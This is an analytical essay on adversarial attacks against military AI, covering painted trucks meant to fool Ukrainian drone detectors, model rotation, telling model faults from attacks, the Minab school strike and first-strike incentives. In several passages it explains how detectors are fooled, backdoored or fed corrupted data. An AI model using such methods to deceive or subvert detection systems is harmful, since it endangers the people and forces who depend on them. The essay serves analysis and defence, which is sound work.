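The failure may not show up in the strike totals either. Suppose Ukraine normally hits 700 trucks a month, and one truck in twenty gets a pattern that halves the drones' chance of hitting it. The monthly total falls by 2.5%, or about 18 hits. Chance alone would typically move the total by about $\sqrt{700} \approx 26$. Much else also changed, and the total rose by 140 between August and September.

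The stripes were an unusually easy case because anyone on social media could see them, so Ukraine could start collecting pictures before it knew that the software had missed any trucks. But a pattern that looked to people like ordinary camouflage or dried mud might keep working until somebody reviewed footage that the software had marked as empty.

That reviewer would then have to find the cause. The model may have missed the truck because of the pattern painted on it, or because of dust, low sun, a dirty lens or a mistake in the last software update. If the unit kept the video, an engineer can edit the pattern out of the frames and run them through the model again. If the model now finds the truck, the pattern probably caused the miss.

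Retraining can also do harm. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may start flagging similar patterns, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The danger is greater with army trucks disguised as civilian ones, because every example added to the training set trains the model to classify civilian-looking trucks as targets.

### What is it worth to switch between models?

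An operator who keeps spare models can also rotate them, so the attacker doesn't know which one to design for. RAND's small image classifier gives a rough idea of the benefit. An attack cut its accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

Suppose the operator has two such models, uses each half the time, and the attacker has to guess which one is in use. The average accuracy is

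$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 18\% = 13\%$$

With $k$ models in equal rotation, accuracy under attack is $18 - 10/k$ per cent, so ten models give 17% and adding more can't raise it above 18%. Switching therefore recovers at most 10 of the 65 percentage points that the attack removed, because an attack on one model mostly works on the others too. These figures come from a toy model that sorts tiny photographs and are an illustration, not a forecast for drones.

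Switching between models helps slightly more if they have been hardened. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy against an attack computed on the same network and 64.2% against one computed on a separately trained copy, so alternating between two such networks would average about 57%. Hiding how the models were trained would help far more, because an attack computed on a copy trained without hardening barely worked.

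These figures overstate the operator's protection, since an attacker who knows about both models can compute a single pattern against both. But a second model can also help the operator detect failures in the first. If the operator runs it on yesterday's footage and it finds trucks that the first model missed, the operator learns of the failure without anyone having to watch hours of empty road.

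### What the attacker can't see

An attacker would want to test its patterns on the enemy's model before painting them on many trucks. By May 2026, Russian forces had captured a Hornet drone and taken it apart, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that they did not get the software. If that is right, Russian engineers could learn which camera the drone carries, but they had to guess how its model would react to stripes. Even a captured copy would become less useful once Ukraine retrained the model.

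It is also hard to tell whether a disguise has worked. A painted truck may get through because the model missed it, because no drone was near, or because the operator was saving the drone for a fuel tanker. The Azov officer told The War Zone that intelligence staff set priorities among targets, so a drone may detect a truck and still pass it by. Outside observers have the same difficulty. When Andriushchenko saw ammunition trucks moving more freely in June, he told RBC-Ukraine that this was "either desperation or a found solution" (*Russians are increasing ammunition transfers through Mariupol*, 2026).

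The attacker could test the paint by sending out painted and plain trucks in random order and comparing the losses, but the drones could change before the test ended. If plain trucks are lost on 2% of trips and the paint halves that, the attacker would need about 2,300 trips by each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. On a road that carries 20 of these trucks a day, roughly the traffic that Andriushchenko reported, the test would take more than seven months, while the Azov officer says that everything about a drone can change in three months.

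Jamming gives both sides faster feedback than painting a truck does. The drone's pilot sees the picture break up, and the jammer's crew may see the drone lose its way. According to the same officer, satellite navigation or a set of radio frequencies may work today and be useless a month later. An intruder in a computer network can sometimes read the victim's files to check the damage. Someone who paints a truck usually learns nothing about whether the paint works until the truck is destroyed, and little even then.

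### Use it now or save it?

A secret method may stop working once the enemy has seen it, so an attacker must decide when it is worth using. The British faced this choice with Window, which they held back partly for fear that Germany would copy it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long examined a related peacetime choice, whether to show a rival a secret capability to influence its behaviour or keep it hidden for war. They argue that revealing makes more sense if the state has other ways to do the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter the capability even after learning of it. A pattern computed for one detector is a poor candidate for revealing, since the rival can collect pictures of it and retrain the detector.

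For the choice in wartime, Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) offers a simple model, designed for cyber weapons. Let $S$ be the probability that a method still works next month if the attacker uses it now, and $P$ the probability that it still works if the attacker waits. If using it now brings a gain $G$, and having it available next month is worth $V$, then the attacker should use it now when

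$$G + SV > PV, \quad\text{or}\quad G > (P-S)\,V$$

A conspicuous paint scheme might have $S = 0.3$. If the operator rarely updates its models, $P$ might be 0.9, and the attacker should wait unless today's gain is more than 60% of $V$. If the operator retrains every few weeks for unrelated reasons, $P$ might fall to 0.5, and the threshold drops to 20%. Frequent retraining gives an attacker a reason to use its secret countermeasures early, on ordinary convoys, and have fewer left for a major battle. It can also increase the pressure to strike early in a crisis.

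A method that the operator can't easily notice has a high $S$, so there is little reason to save it for later. Algorithmic countermeasures differ most from jamming in this respect, because the victim usually detects jamming at once. They also differ from cyber weapons once discovered. A software patch normally closes a particular hole on every computer that installs it, but the retrained Go programs still lost to variants of the attack they had been trained to resist. An attacker whose pattern stops working may therefore only need to alter it.

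### Which side does adaptation favour?

A short-lived countermeasure can still be worthwhile. Modern War Institute observes that by the time the enemy identifies one of Ukraine's decoy air-defence launchers, the decoy has already delayed the attack and given the real unit time to fire or move. Paint is also cheap, while the operator must spend days of skilled work on each new pattern. Moore worried that programmers could spend inordinate time on computer vision for very little gain, because another pattern would arrive.

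The attacker's protection depends on which side adapts faster. If the operator needs 20 days to catch up with each pattern and the attacker changes patterns every 60 days, the paint works a third of the time. If the attacker changes them every 20 days, it works all the time, provided that every new pattern fools the current model, which is hard to achieve for an attacker who can't test the patterns. The attacker also has to repaint every truck, while the operator can copy one file to every drone. And a model trained on many different paint schemes may learn to rely more on a truck's shape, although the Go results give reason not to count on this.

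In Ukraine, the side operating the drones has had the advantage so far. ACLED's *Ukraine's drone campaign is dismantling Russia's military supply network* (2026) attributes the campaign's success partly to Ukraine's responses to Russian adaptations. Brave1 said that the Russians were adapting but that Ukraine was adapting faster, according to an Economist article republished by Infobae. Brave1 is an interested party, but the rising number of hits is consistent with its claim. The advantage has not been permanent, however. In October, about five months after Ukraine announced the campaign, a Ukrainian officer wrote that Russia had to some extent learned to counter the Hornet, according to UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*. The report doesn't say how, and nothing in it suggests that Russia used paint.

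Much of Ukraine's advantage over painted trucks probably comes from the people who watch the video, because they can recognise a striped truck the day it first appears, without retraining. According to the same Economist article, people still fly most combat drones remotely, but Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones this year, and software will have to do more of the watching. People will then be less likely to see the trucks that the software misses, and how long a disguise lasts will depend more on how quickly the operator notices it and retrains the software.

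## Would a failing model be taken for an attack?

If Ukraine takes a week to work out why a detector missed a painted truck, a few more trucks get through. If a model that watches for missiles or warships fails while two nuclear powers are close to war, a mistake about the cause could do far more harm. Some researchers fear that leaders might mistake an ordinary fault for an enemy attack and retaliate, or mistake an attack for a fault and ignore it until the damage is done. They argue that models fail on their own, that an attack can look like such a failure, and that leaders in a crisis have to judge quickly which it was.

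### Ordinary failures

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data in which the Maven Smart System identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time.

Older automated weapons failed too. In March 2003 a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. According to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the inquiry found faults in the system's identification logic, procedures and equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz attributes the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year to false confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that such accidents can begin years earlier, in the way armed forces buy software. If operators first try a system at the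 end of its development, it is too late to change the basic design.

Horowitz points out that armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly, and have held back from using AI in critical systems partly because they can't fully validate it. Strict testing makes failures rarer, but that also makes each one more suspicious. Users will restart a model that fails every week and carry on, but they will wonder who caused the failure if a model that has worked for two years fails on the night a rival's fleet puts to sea.

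### Would an attack leave different traces?

Security staff who suspect an attack on a computer normally look for a break-in. Waltzman and Szayna (2019) pointed out in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* that an attacker can deceive a model without one, by controlling what it sees. The access records may then show nothing unusual. Even if staff find the input that caused the error, they may not be able to tell whether someone arranged it deliberately. In one experiment the paper describes, turning a revolver to a different angle made a vision system label it a mousetrap, and a revolver can lie at that angle by chance.

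A failure can have many possible causes, which adds to the difficulty. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: errors that engineers can identify, errors that they can't, and natural distortion of a signal. She also lists deliberate disruption by a government and accidental or unauthorised disruption. For example, a foreign intruder who meant only to copy a model might damage it by mistake, leaving the victim with a failure that is neither a simple fault nor a planned attack.

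Kunertova expects the growing complexity of military AI to make foreign interference harder to distinguish from system failure. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, writes that even a model's designers often can't reconstruct how it reached an answer. He compares this with an old problem in nuclear strategy, where deterrence suffers if a state can't tell who attacked it.

Operators can still run useful checks. They can feed the saved input to the previous version of the model, and if that version gets it right, the latest update is the most likely cause. They can also compare a camera's reading with a radar's, or ask whether other units had the same problem. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, proposes logging every error in detail, which would help to separate a model's own limitations from outside causes. A log kept in peacetime would also show how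 often the model fails in similar weather or over similar terrain.

These checks are better at confirming a fault than at confirming an attack. A cracked lens or a bad update is evidence of a fault, but failing to find one doesn't prove that an enemy was involved. Even if the operator establishes that there was an attack, it still has to identify the attacker. That is easier with a painted truck, which belongs to a known army, than with a poisoned document on a public website, which could come from almost anyone.

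### How the starting belief changes the answer

A simple calculation shows why the same failure can look harmless in one month and hostile in the next. Let $A$ mean that an attack is under way and $F$ that the model has failed. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(\text{no } A\mid F)} = \frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(F\mid \text{no } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{no } A)}$$

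The last fraction is the odds of an attack before seeing the failure, and the left side is the odds after seeing it. The middle fraction measures how strongly the failure points to an attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure is three times as likely under attack as without one. In a quiet month, leaders think an attack is 5% likely, which is odds of 1 to 19. The failure changes the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%, so a fault is still much more likely than an attack. In a crisis, the same leaders start from 40%, or 2 to 3. The failure changes the odds to 6 to 3, or about 67%, so an attack is now more likely than a fault. The leaders reason correctly both times and reach different conclusions only because their starting beliefs differ. Those beliefs rest on politics and intelligence and may be wrong.

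The factor of three may not hold in a crisis, though. Suppose the model normally fails on 1% of days, and an attack raises that to 3%. In a crisis, both sides move their forces, change their camouflage and fly in bad weather, so the model operates in conditions unlike those in its training data. If it then fails on 4% of days without an attack and 6% with one, the factor is only 1.5. A failure then raises the probability of an attack from 40% to 50%, and leaders who kept using the peacetime factor would overestimate that probability.

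Further evidence can change the estimate substantially. Suppose engineers find a faulty update, and such updates turn up in half of all innocent failures but in only 5% of those that occur under attack. That finding divides the odds of an attack by ten, lowering the probability from 67% to about 17%. A second model's failure would instead raise the 67% to 86% if it were independent of the first. But if both models received the same update, leaders learn almost nothing new from the second failure.

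### How long do leaders have?

In the best-known case of a judgement under time pressure, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The system used no machine learning, and Petrov was judging whether the missiles were real, not whether someone had tampered with the system. Horowitz uses the case to show how much can depend on one person's willingness to distrust a machine.

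He worries that an AI warning system could make that harder. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones, and an enemy might spoof it. An officer might trust the system too much and accept a false warning, or a government might trust it so completely that it removes the officer from the decision.

Horowitz also makes the opposite case, arguing that software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. Governments have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, and American policy in 2022 required a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Too little trust could also be dangerous if officers ignored a system better than they were at spotting false alarms.

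Missile warning is an extreme case because a decision may be needed within minutes. Most failures of recognition and decision-support models leave hours or days for checking. Even a late check can help, as when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship after aircraft were already in the air. The third step of the argument is therefore strongest for a small number of systems, while for the rest leaders often set the deadline themselves.

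### From a wrong judgement to a wider war

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a CSET study by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, describes three ways AI failures could escalate a conflict.

An attack can have effects that the attacker didn't intend. An army might mean to disable one model for an hour but also bring down other systems that depend on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Adversarial attacks and AI systems* notes that it is hard to predict how a system will respond to an attack. The victim would see the whole collapse and might assume that the attacker had planned it.

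In the second, an insecure or badly trained system gives leaders false information, and they take a step they otherwise wouldn't have. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, applies this to nuclear weapons. Even if a state keeps AI out of its nuclear command system, that system may still draw on surveillance data that AI has processed. An attacker who corrupts the surveillance could create the appearance of an imminent threat.

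In the third, a side discovers that somebody has compromised one of its models and loses confidence in the forces that rely on it. If war already seems close, its leaders may escalate on purpose. This can happen even if they are right about the compromise, because they can't tell how far the damage goes.

To reduce these risks, Hoffman and Kim recommend giving AI narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an enemy's intentions. They also want senior leaders to help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise a failure.

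The main objection is that states rarely go to war over a computer failure. Kunertova argues that physical damage and casualties drive escalation, whether or not AI is involved. She describes a workshop where experts considered how NATO should respond to a hypothetical mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes. If experts were that restrained about an open attack, a model that fails without hurting anyone seems unlikely to cause a war by itself. But workshop participants have time to think and nothing at stake, and a real failure might coincide with deaths.

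None of these predictions has been properly tested. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that claims about AI destabilising crises rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. The same objection applies to Hoffman and Kim's three paths, which are plausible but were reasoned out rather than observed in a real crisis.

### The school in Minab

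On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are slightly higher. The strike was a grave error in a campaign that relied heavily on AI, and press accounts of the investigation mention no enemy interference.

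They mainly blame outdated information. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. The targeting database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database.

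Haste and misplaced trust then made the mistake harder to catch. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to review targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked to protect civilians. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. It has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had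 played in this strike.

Santoro calls Minab a failure of data, because a person who consulted the same database would have made the same mistake. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account. The old record caused the error, and reliance on the software made people less likely to question it.

An enemy could have caused the same strike by changing the database entry, and investigators would have needed that entry's history to tell the difference. Yet nobody seems to have suspected Iran, even in the middle of a war. One likely reason is that Iran had no obvious interest in directing a missile at its own school. Attackers try to cause failures that help them, so whom an error helps is evidence of whether it was an attack. A radar model's failure should therefore get a higher factor in Bayes' rule if it comes just before an air raid than if it comes at a moment useful to nobody.

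A full explanation can also be slow to arrive. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States had fired the missiles, but finding out why took months. The inquiry began in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that part of the work had been held up. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the findings had been almost ready for months but would not be released until after the 3 November elections. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published them.

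Politics may explain much of that delay, and a government could brief a rival privately much sooner, but the rival would have to believe the explanation. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who took part in the dialogue with Sisson and Sun, notes that outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites use AI. A government that truthfully blames its software therefore has little proof, and one that attacked on purpose can give the same excuse. Sun therefore suggests adding technical checks to crisis hotlines.

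### Attacks dismissed as faults

The opposite error, mistaking an attack for a fault, gets less attention, although the calculation suggests that it should be common in peacetime. When a failure has a 14% chance of being an attack, leaders would reasonably treat it as a fault. If they did so 100 times, they would be right about 86 times and miss about 14 attacks. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to start early, while suspicion is low, and to keep each failure small.

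Attackers of industrial machinery have already concealed their sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while showing their operators normal readings. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how the Russian hacking group Sandworm, beginning with the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015, learned to cause physical effects while concealing its manipulation. Neither attack fooled a machine-learning model, but a model's operators would find an attack even harder to recognize, because they expect the model to make some errors anyway.

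There appears to be no public case of an army dismissing an attack on a model as a fault, though one could easily stay unknown. In a related failure, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, the day after the Minab strike. Radar never detected the drone, and a loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The attack was missed rather than dismissed, because the soldiers had no warning to misjudge. The Army's report took nine months, and more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages are blank.

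An operator can limit both errors by choosing a first response that makes sense whatever the cause. It can stop relying on the failed model, switch to other sensors or to people, save the data for investigators and put its forces on guard without firing. Saltini likewise recommends keeping the ability to return to manual control. Returning to manual control is easiest when the model only assists people who could do the work without it. Where Maven has replaced most of the staff, commanders would face more pressure to decide at once whether to trust it again.

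## Do these attacks make striking first more attractive?

A government might also deliberately attack a rival's models early in a crisis, expecting the attack to work best before the rival is ready. This would threaten strategic stability, a condition in which no rival has a strong reason to strike first or race for new weapons.

### A strength that is also a weak point

Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, called the underlying problem the capability-vulnerability paradox. Relying on digital networks makes a force fight better, but it also increases what the force loses if those networks fail. One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile with an advertised 50% chance of destroying its target using the old analogue radar and 72% to 99% using a digital upgrade. But the upgraded radar takes data from a network that an enemy can attack, and crews trained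 on its automated displays may lose the skill to tell when someone is deceiving it.

Schneider argued that this dependence gives both sides a reason to move first. The weaker side can't win unless it cripples the stronger side's networks, so it wants to attack them at the start. The stronger side knows this, and may try to destroy the weaker side's means of attack before the weaker side can use them. She compared this to the dependence on oil that armed forces developed when engines made them more powerful. An American oil embargo was a major factor in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

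In a 2019 article, Schneider argued that the danger depends on how much a force relies on the new capability and how well an adversary can exploit its weaknesses. Her evidence is a comparison of past military revolutions. Her dissertation, *The Information Revolution and International Stability* (2018), also analyses six years of crisis wargames, but uses them to study how American decision-makers see cyber operations and escalation. The paradox therefore rests on historical analogy, and applying it to machine-learning models adds a second analogy, from networks to models.

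### How much does moving first gain?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 70% chance of winning a war if its attack on the enemy's models works and 40% if it doesn't. The attack works 60% of the time as an opening move. Later, when the enemy has turned to backups and put more people on watch, it works only 20% of the time. The chances of victory are

$$\text{moving first: } 0.6\times 70\% + 0.4\times 40\% = 58\%$$

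$$\text{waiting: } 0.2\times 70\% + 0.8\times 40\% = 46\%$$

Moving first is worth 12 percentage points. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the attack's chances of working early and late, and $W$ and $L$ are the chances of victory with and without a successful attack, the gain is

$$(p_1-p_2)(W-L)$$

Good backups reduce the second factor. Suppose the enemy can fight almost as well without its models, so that a successful attack raises the chance of victory only to 50%. Moving first then gives a 46% chance of winning, and waiting gives 42%. The gain from moving first shrinks from 12 points to 4, even though the attack works as often as before.

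For this reason Schneider thought the most stable force was one that uses digital technology but can fight without it. Building such a force requires money and training time, and the force loses some of its effectiveness. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, likewise treats how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure as a key factor in nuclear risk.

A gain of 12 points doesn't make war attractive by itself, because the state could also stay at peace. Let $q$ be its leaders' estimate of the probability that war will come anyway, and suppose they value peace at 90% of a victory and defeat at nothing. Striking first is then the better choice if

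$$58 > 90(1-q) + 46q, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \frac{32}{44} \approx 73\%$$

The threshold rises to about 92% if the other side has good backups. If moving first brought no advantage, these leaders would never start a war, however likely they thought one was.

When both sides make this calculation, each knows that the other may be tempted to strike first. That raises its own estimate of $q$, and its preparations then alarm the other. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described this mutual alarm in a passage that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints. He wrote that the worst case is one in which each side thinks it can win by getting "the jump on the other" and will lose if it is slow. His example is 1914, when railway timetables and army reserves made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop.

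### Do attacks on models work best at the start?

The example assumes that the attack's success rate falls from 60% to 20% if the attacker waits. For that to happen, the enemy has to do something when a crisis begins, such as switch to reserve models, cut off outside data or assign more analysts to check the results. If it does none of this, a secret pattern computed for its detector may work as well in the third month of the war as on the first day. Window, for example, still surprised the Germans nearly four years into their war with Britain.

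The attacker also has to believe the 60% figure, although it usually can't test a pattern on the enemy's model. If the true figures are 30% early and 10% late, moving first gains 6 points instead of 12, and leaders with the same preferences would have to think war was about 87% likely before they struck. A general who can choose between bombing a radar station and fooling its software would probably bomb it, since photographs can show whether the bombs hit.

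The argument is stronger for backdoors. An attacker who has planted one can expect to lose it when the operator replaces the model, so if a crisis prompts the operator to update its software, the attacker has to use the backdoor before the update. But planting a backdoor in a military model and keeping it there is much harder than painting a truck to fool the model.

The stronger side's incentive to strike first changes more when models replace networks. In Schneider's account, the stronger state strikes to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks. It could bomb a jamming station or a hacking unit's headquarters, but bombing wouldn't remove a backdoor from its own model and would do little against paint designed to fool that model. It might still want to fight early, while its models work and before the enemy has studied them, but this reason is weaker because it could also prepare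 backups.

### RAND's five findings

The most direct study of this question is RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office. It uses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical national infrastructure could affect strategic stability. Such scenarios can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen. An earlier RAND study for the British government, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), stressed "deep uncertainty" about the effects of military AI.

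RAND's first finding is that adversaries and allies will have less faith in Britain's defences if they believe British AI is easy to attack, even if that belief is wrong. Allies may be harder to convince. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) quotes Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, as saying that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians but reassuring the Europeans took 95%. A small doubt about Britain's models might therefore worry an ally such as Estonia even if enemies are still deterred.

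Such doubts are hard to remove without helping an attacker. Kunertova advises NATO to show that it is resilient while hiding how its sensitive AI systems work, so that an adversary can't judge what an attack would achieve. But an ally who can't see the system has only NATO's word that it is robust. Public exercises with the models switched off would be more convincing, without revealing anything about the weights.

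The second finding is that attacks on AI may favour offence over defence. Saltini's reasons are that attacking a system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training it, and that making a system more resilient often reduces its performance. Models tested on standard photograph collections do perform worse after hardening, which supports the second reason. The first holds for altered image files, but Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about physical attacks, because those attacks require so much knowledge of the target.

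Easy attacks on models don't necessarily make it easier to attack a country. A country under invasion can attack the models in the invader's drones by using decoys and paint to hide its guns, and the invader can use the same methods to hide its advancing columns. The effect on war depends on which side relies more on its models. An army that has to find and hit a dispersed defender from the air probably relies on them heavily, and so does a defender who has replaced soldiers with drones along a thinly held border.

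RAND's third finding is that leaders may miscalculate because they can't tell an ordinary malfunction from an attack. Its fourth is that attackers become even harder to identify as attack tools spread to non-state groups. The software libraries are free, and a militant group could publish false documents as easily as a government could. Such a group might want two states to fight and might have less to fear from retaliation than either of them. But it would have much more trouble than a government in reaching classified data or a military supplier, so the fourth finding is more persuasive for systems that use public information than for missile warning.

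The fifth finding is entanglement, meaning that armed forces often send conventional and nuclear messages through the same command, control and communications (C3) systems. Suppose one satellite network carries both battlefield drone video and warnings of missile launches, and the same software filters both. An attacker who corrupts that software to hide some tanks would also weaken the other side's ability to detect a nuclear attack. The victim might conclude that the attacker was preparing a nuclear attack. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's action crosses a line without that side knowing or intending it.

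Separating the systems would remove this danger, but a state would then need two sets of satellites and software. The attacker can also reduce the risk by avoiding shared systems, but it has to know which ones are shared, and states keep that secret.

SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, argues that AI can influence nuclear escalation even when it is used only in conventional forces, by shortening the time for decisions or by giving leaders a recommendation to act whose basis they can't examine. It also warns about autonomous conventional weapons that could threaten a rival's nuclear forces. These arguments describe how escalation could happen, and no crisis has yet tested them.

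### What the Atlantic Council's workshop found

Kunertova's study is more reassuring. She first reviewed open sources and interviewed experts. Policy specialists and scholars then met in Washington for an off-the-record workshop to challenge the assumptions from that stage. Finally, she wrote scenarios for the future.

The participants considered seven responses to the imagined drone attack on the Baltic region and ranked them by how escalatory they seemed.

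| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy; electronic warfare | First choices, often used together |
| Conventional strikes; cyberattack; lasers and microwave weapons | Second line of response |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, not immediately |
| Nuclear weapon designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse | Least likely and most escalatory; unacceptable over NATO territory |

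The last option is on the list because a nuclear explosion produces a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Some writers, including Russian ones, treat such a weapon as a form of electronic warfare, and Kunertova asked whether the spread of military AI would make its use more likely. The participants thought it would not, and their reasons included the taboo on nuclear use and the danger of lowering the threshold for using larger nuclear weapons.

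If Kunertova is right that escalation results from effects on the ground and not from the use of AI, fooling a model without hurting anyone is a relatively safe way to begin a confrontation. That relative safety might also tempt a government to try it early.

The ranking doesn't fully support her conclusion, though. The participants rejected the nuclear pulse largely because it was nuclear, and the nuclear taboo applies regardless of casualties, so both the kind of weapon and its effects mattered to them. Kunertova discusses both ways of thinking and cites wargame research in which attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. That result fits either explanation, since shooting down a drone uses the same missile but kills nobody.

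The workshop also didn't test the event that matters most here, an attack on NATO's own models. Its participants responded to an attack by AI-enabled weapons. Kunertova warns that if a unit can't see or respond without its AI, a successful attack on that AI may justify a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyberattacks would.

The workshop's experts thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding sensors, flooding models with confusing information, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as the most vulnerable part of the system, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. An attacker planning to strike first would therefore have several options that don't require fooling a model. The workshop is better evidence than argument alone, but it records only one group's opinions.

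In one of Kunertova's three scenarios, military AI brings little real advantage, but exaggerated claims about it frighten governments and create a first-strike danger anyway. Nuclear powers believe routine exercises are cover for a surprise attack, and see better surveillance as a threat to the weapons they would need to strike back.

### Could AI expose a rival's nuclear missiles?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If some of them are sure to survive a surprise attack, attacking first brings disaster on the attacker. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on large trucks that move around so that an enemy can't easily find and hit them.

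Geist and Lohn examined whether AI could change this by 2040. Their paper draws on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from AI research, nuclear security and government. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track a rival's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because they thought most learning methods were inherently open to manipulation, so states could fool the AI to hide their launchers.

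The paper also uses a RAND model of the attack itself. Even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is has to allow for its movement while the weapon flies. If the launcher moves at speed $v$ for a time $t$ and each weapon destroys everything within a radius $r$, the attacker needs at least about

$$N \approx \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

weapons to cover everywhere it could be. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 6.7 kilometres away after ten minutes. With a radius of 4 kilometres, the formula gives 2.8, or at least three weapons. If the flight takes only three minutes, the launcher can't get more than 2 kilometres away and one weapon is enough.

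In RAND's more detailed model, an attacker whose missile takes ten minutes to arrive needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to destroy the target. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby, and even conventional weapons might be enough from very close range. Better recognition alone therefore can't disarm a rival, because the attacker also needs weapons close to the target. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons at a distance.

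They add that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. A government that fears its missiles are exposed may build more of them or plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. In 2018 they saw signs of this in Russia, which was investing again in large missiles in fixed silos and planning, if attacked, to fire them while the attack was still under way.

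### How deception can protect those missiles

Geist and Lohn called the participants who stressed AI's openness to manipulation "Subversionists". Their view can support the conclusion that AI strengthens stability or that it weakens it. If a state is confident that it can fool the enemy's tracking model, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack and less need to strike first.

Even modest deception could have a large effect, because an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and the enemy's system finds each with a 95% chance, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 50 is

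$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

and on average 2.5 launchers survive. If deception lowers the chance of finding each one to 80%, ten survive on average, and the chance of finding all of them falls to $0.8^{50}$, about one in 70,000.

That comfort depends on the launchers being found or missed independently. If they all carry the same pattern, which exploits the same flaw in the same model, the model may find all or none of them. If there is an 80% chance that it finds them all, the average number of survivors is still ten, but the state will probably lose its whole force. A state would be unwise to rely for its deterrent on one trick against one model, without also using tunnels, movement at night and decoys that fool several kinds of sensor, because these would fail for different reasons.

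Decoys also multiply the weapons an attacker needs. If ten decoys accompany each launcher and the attacker can't tell them from the real one, it needs 33 warheads instead of three to cover one launcher.

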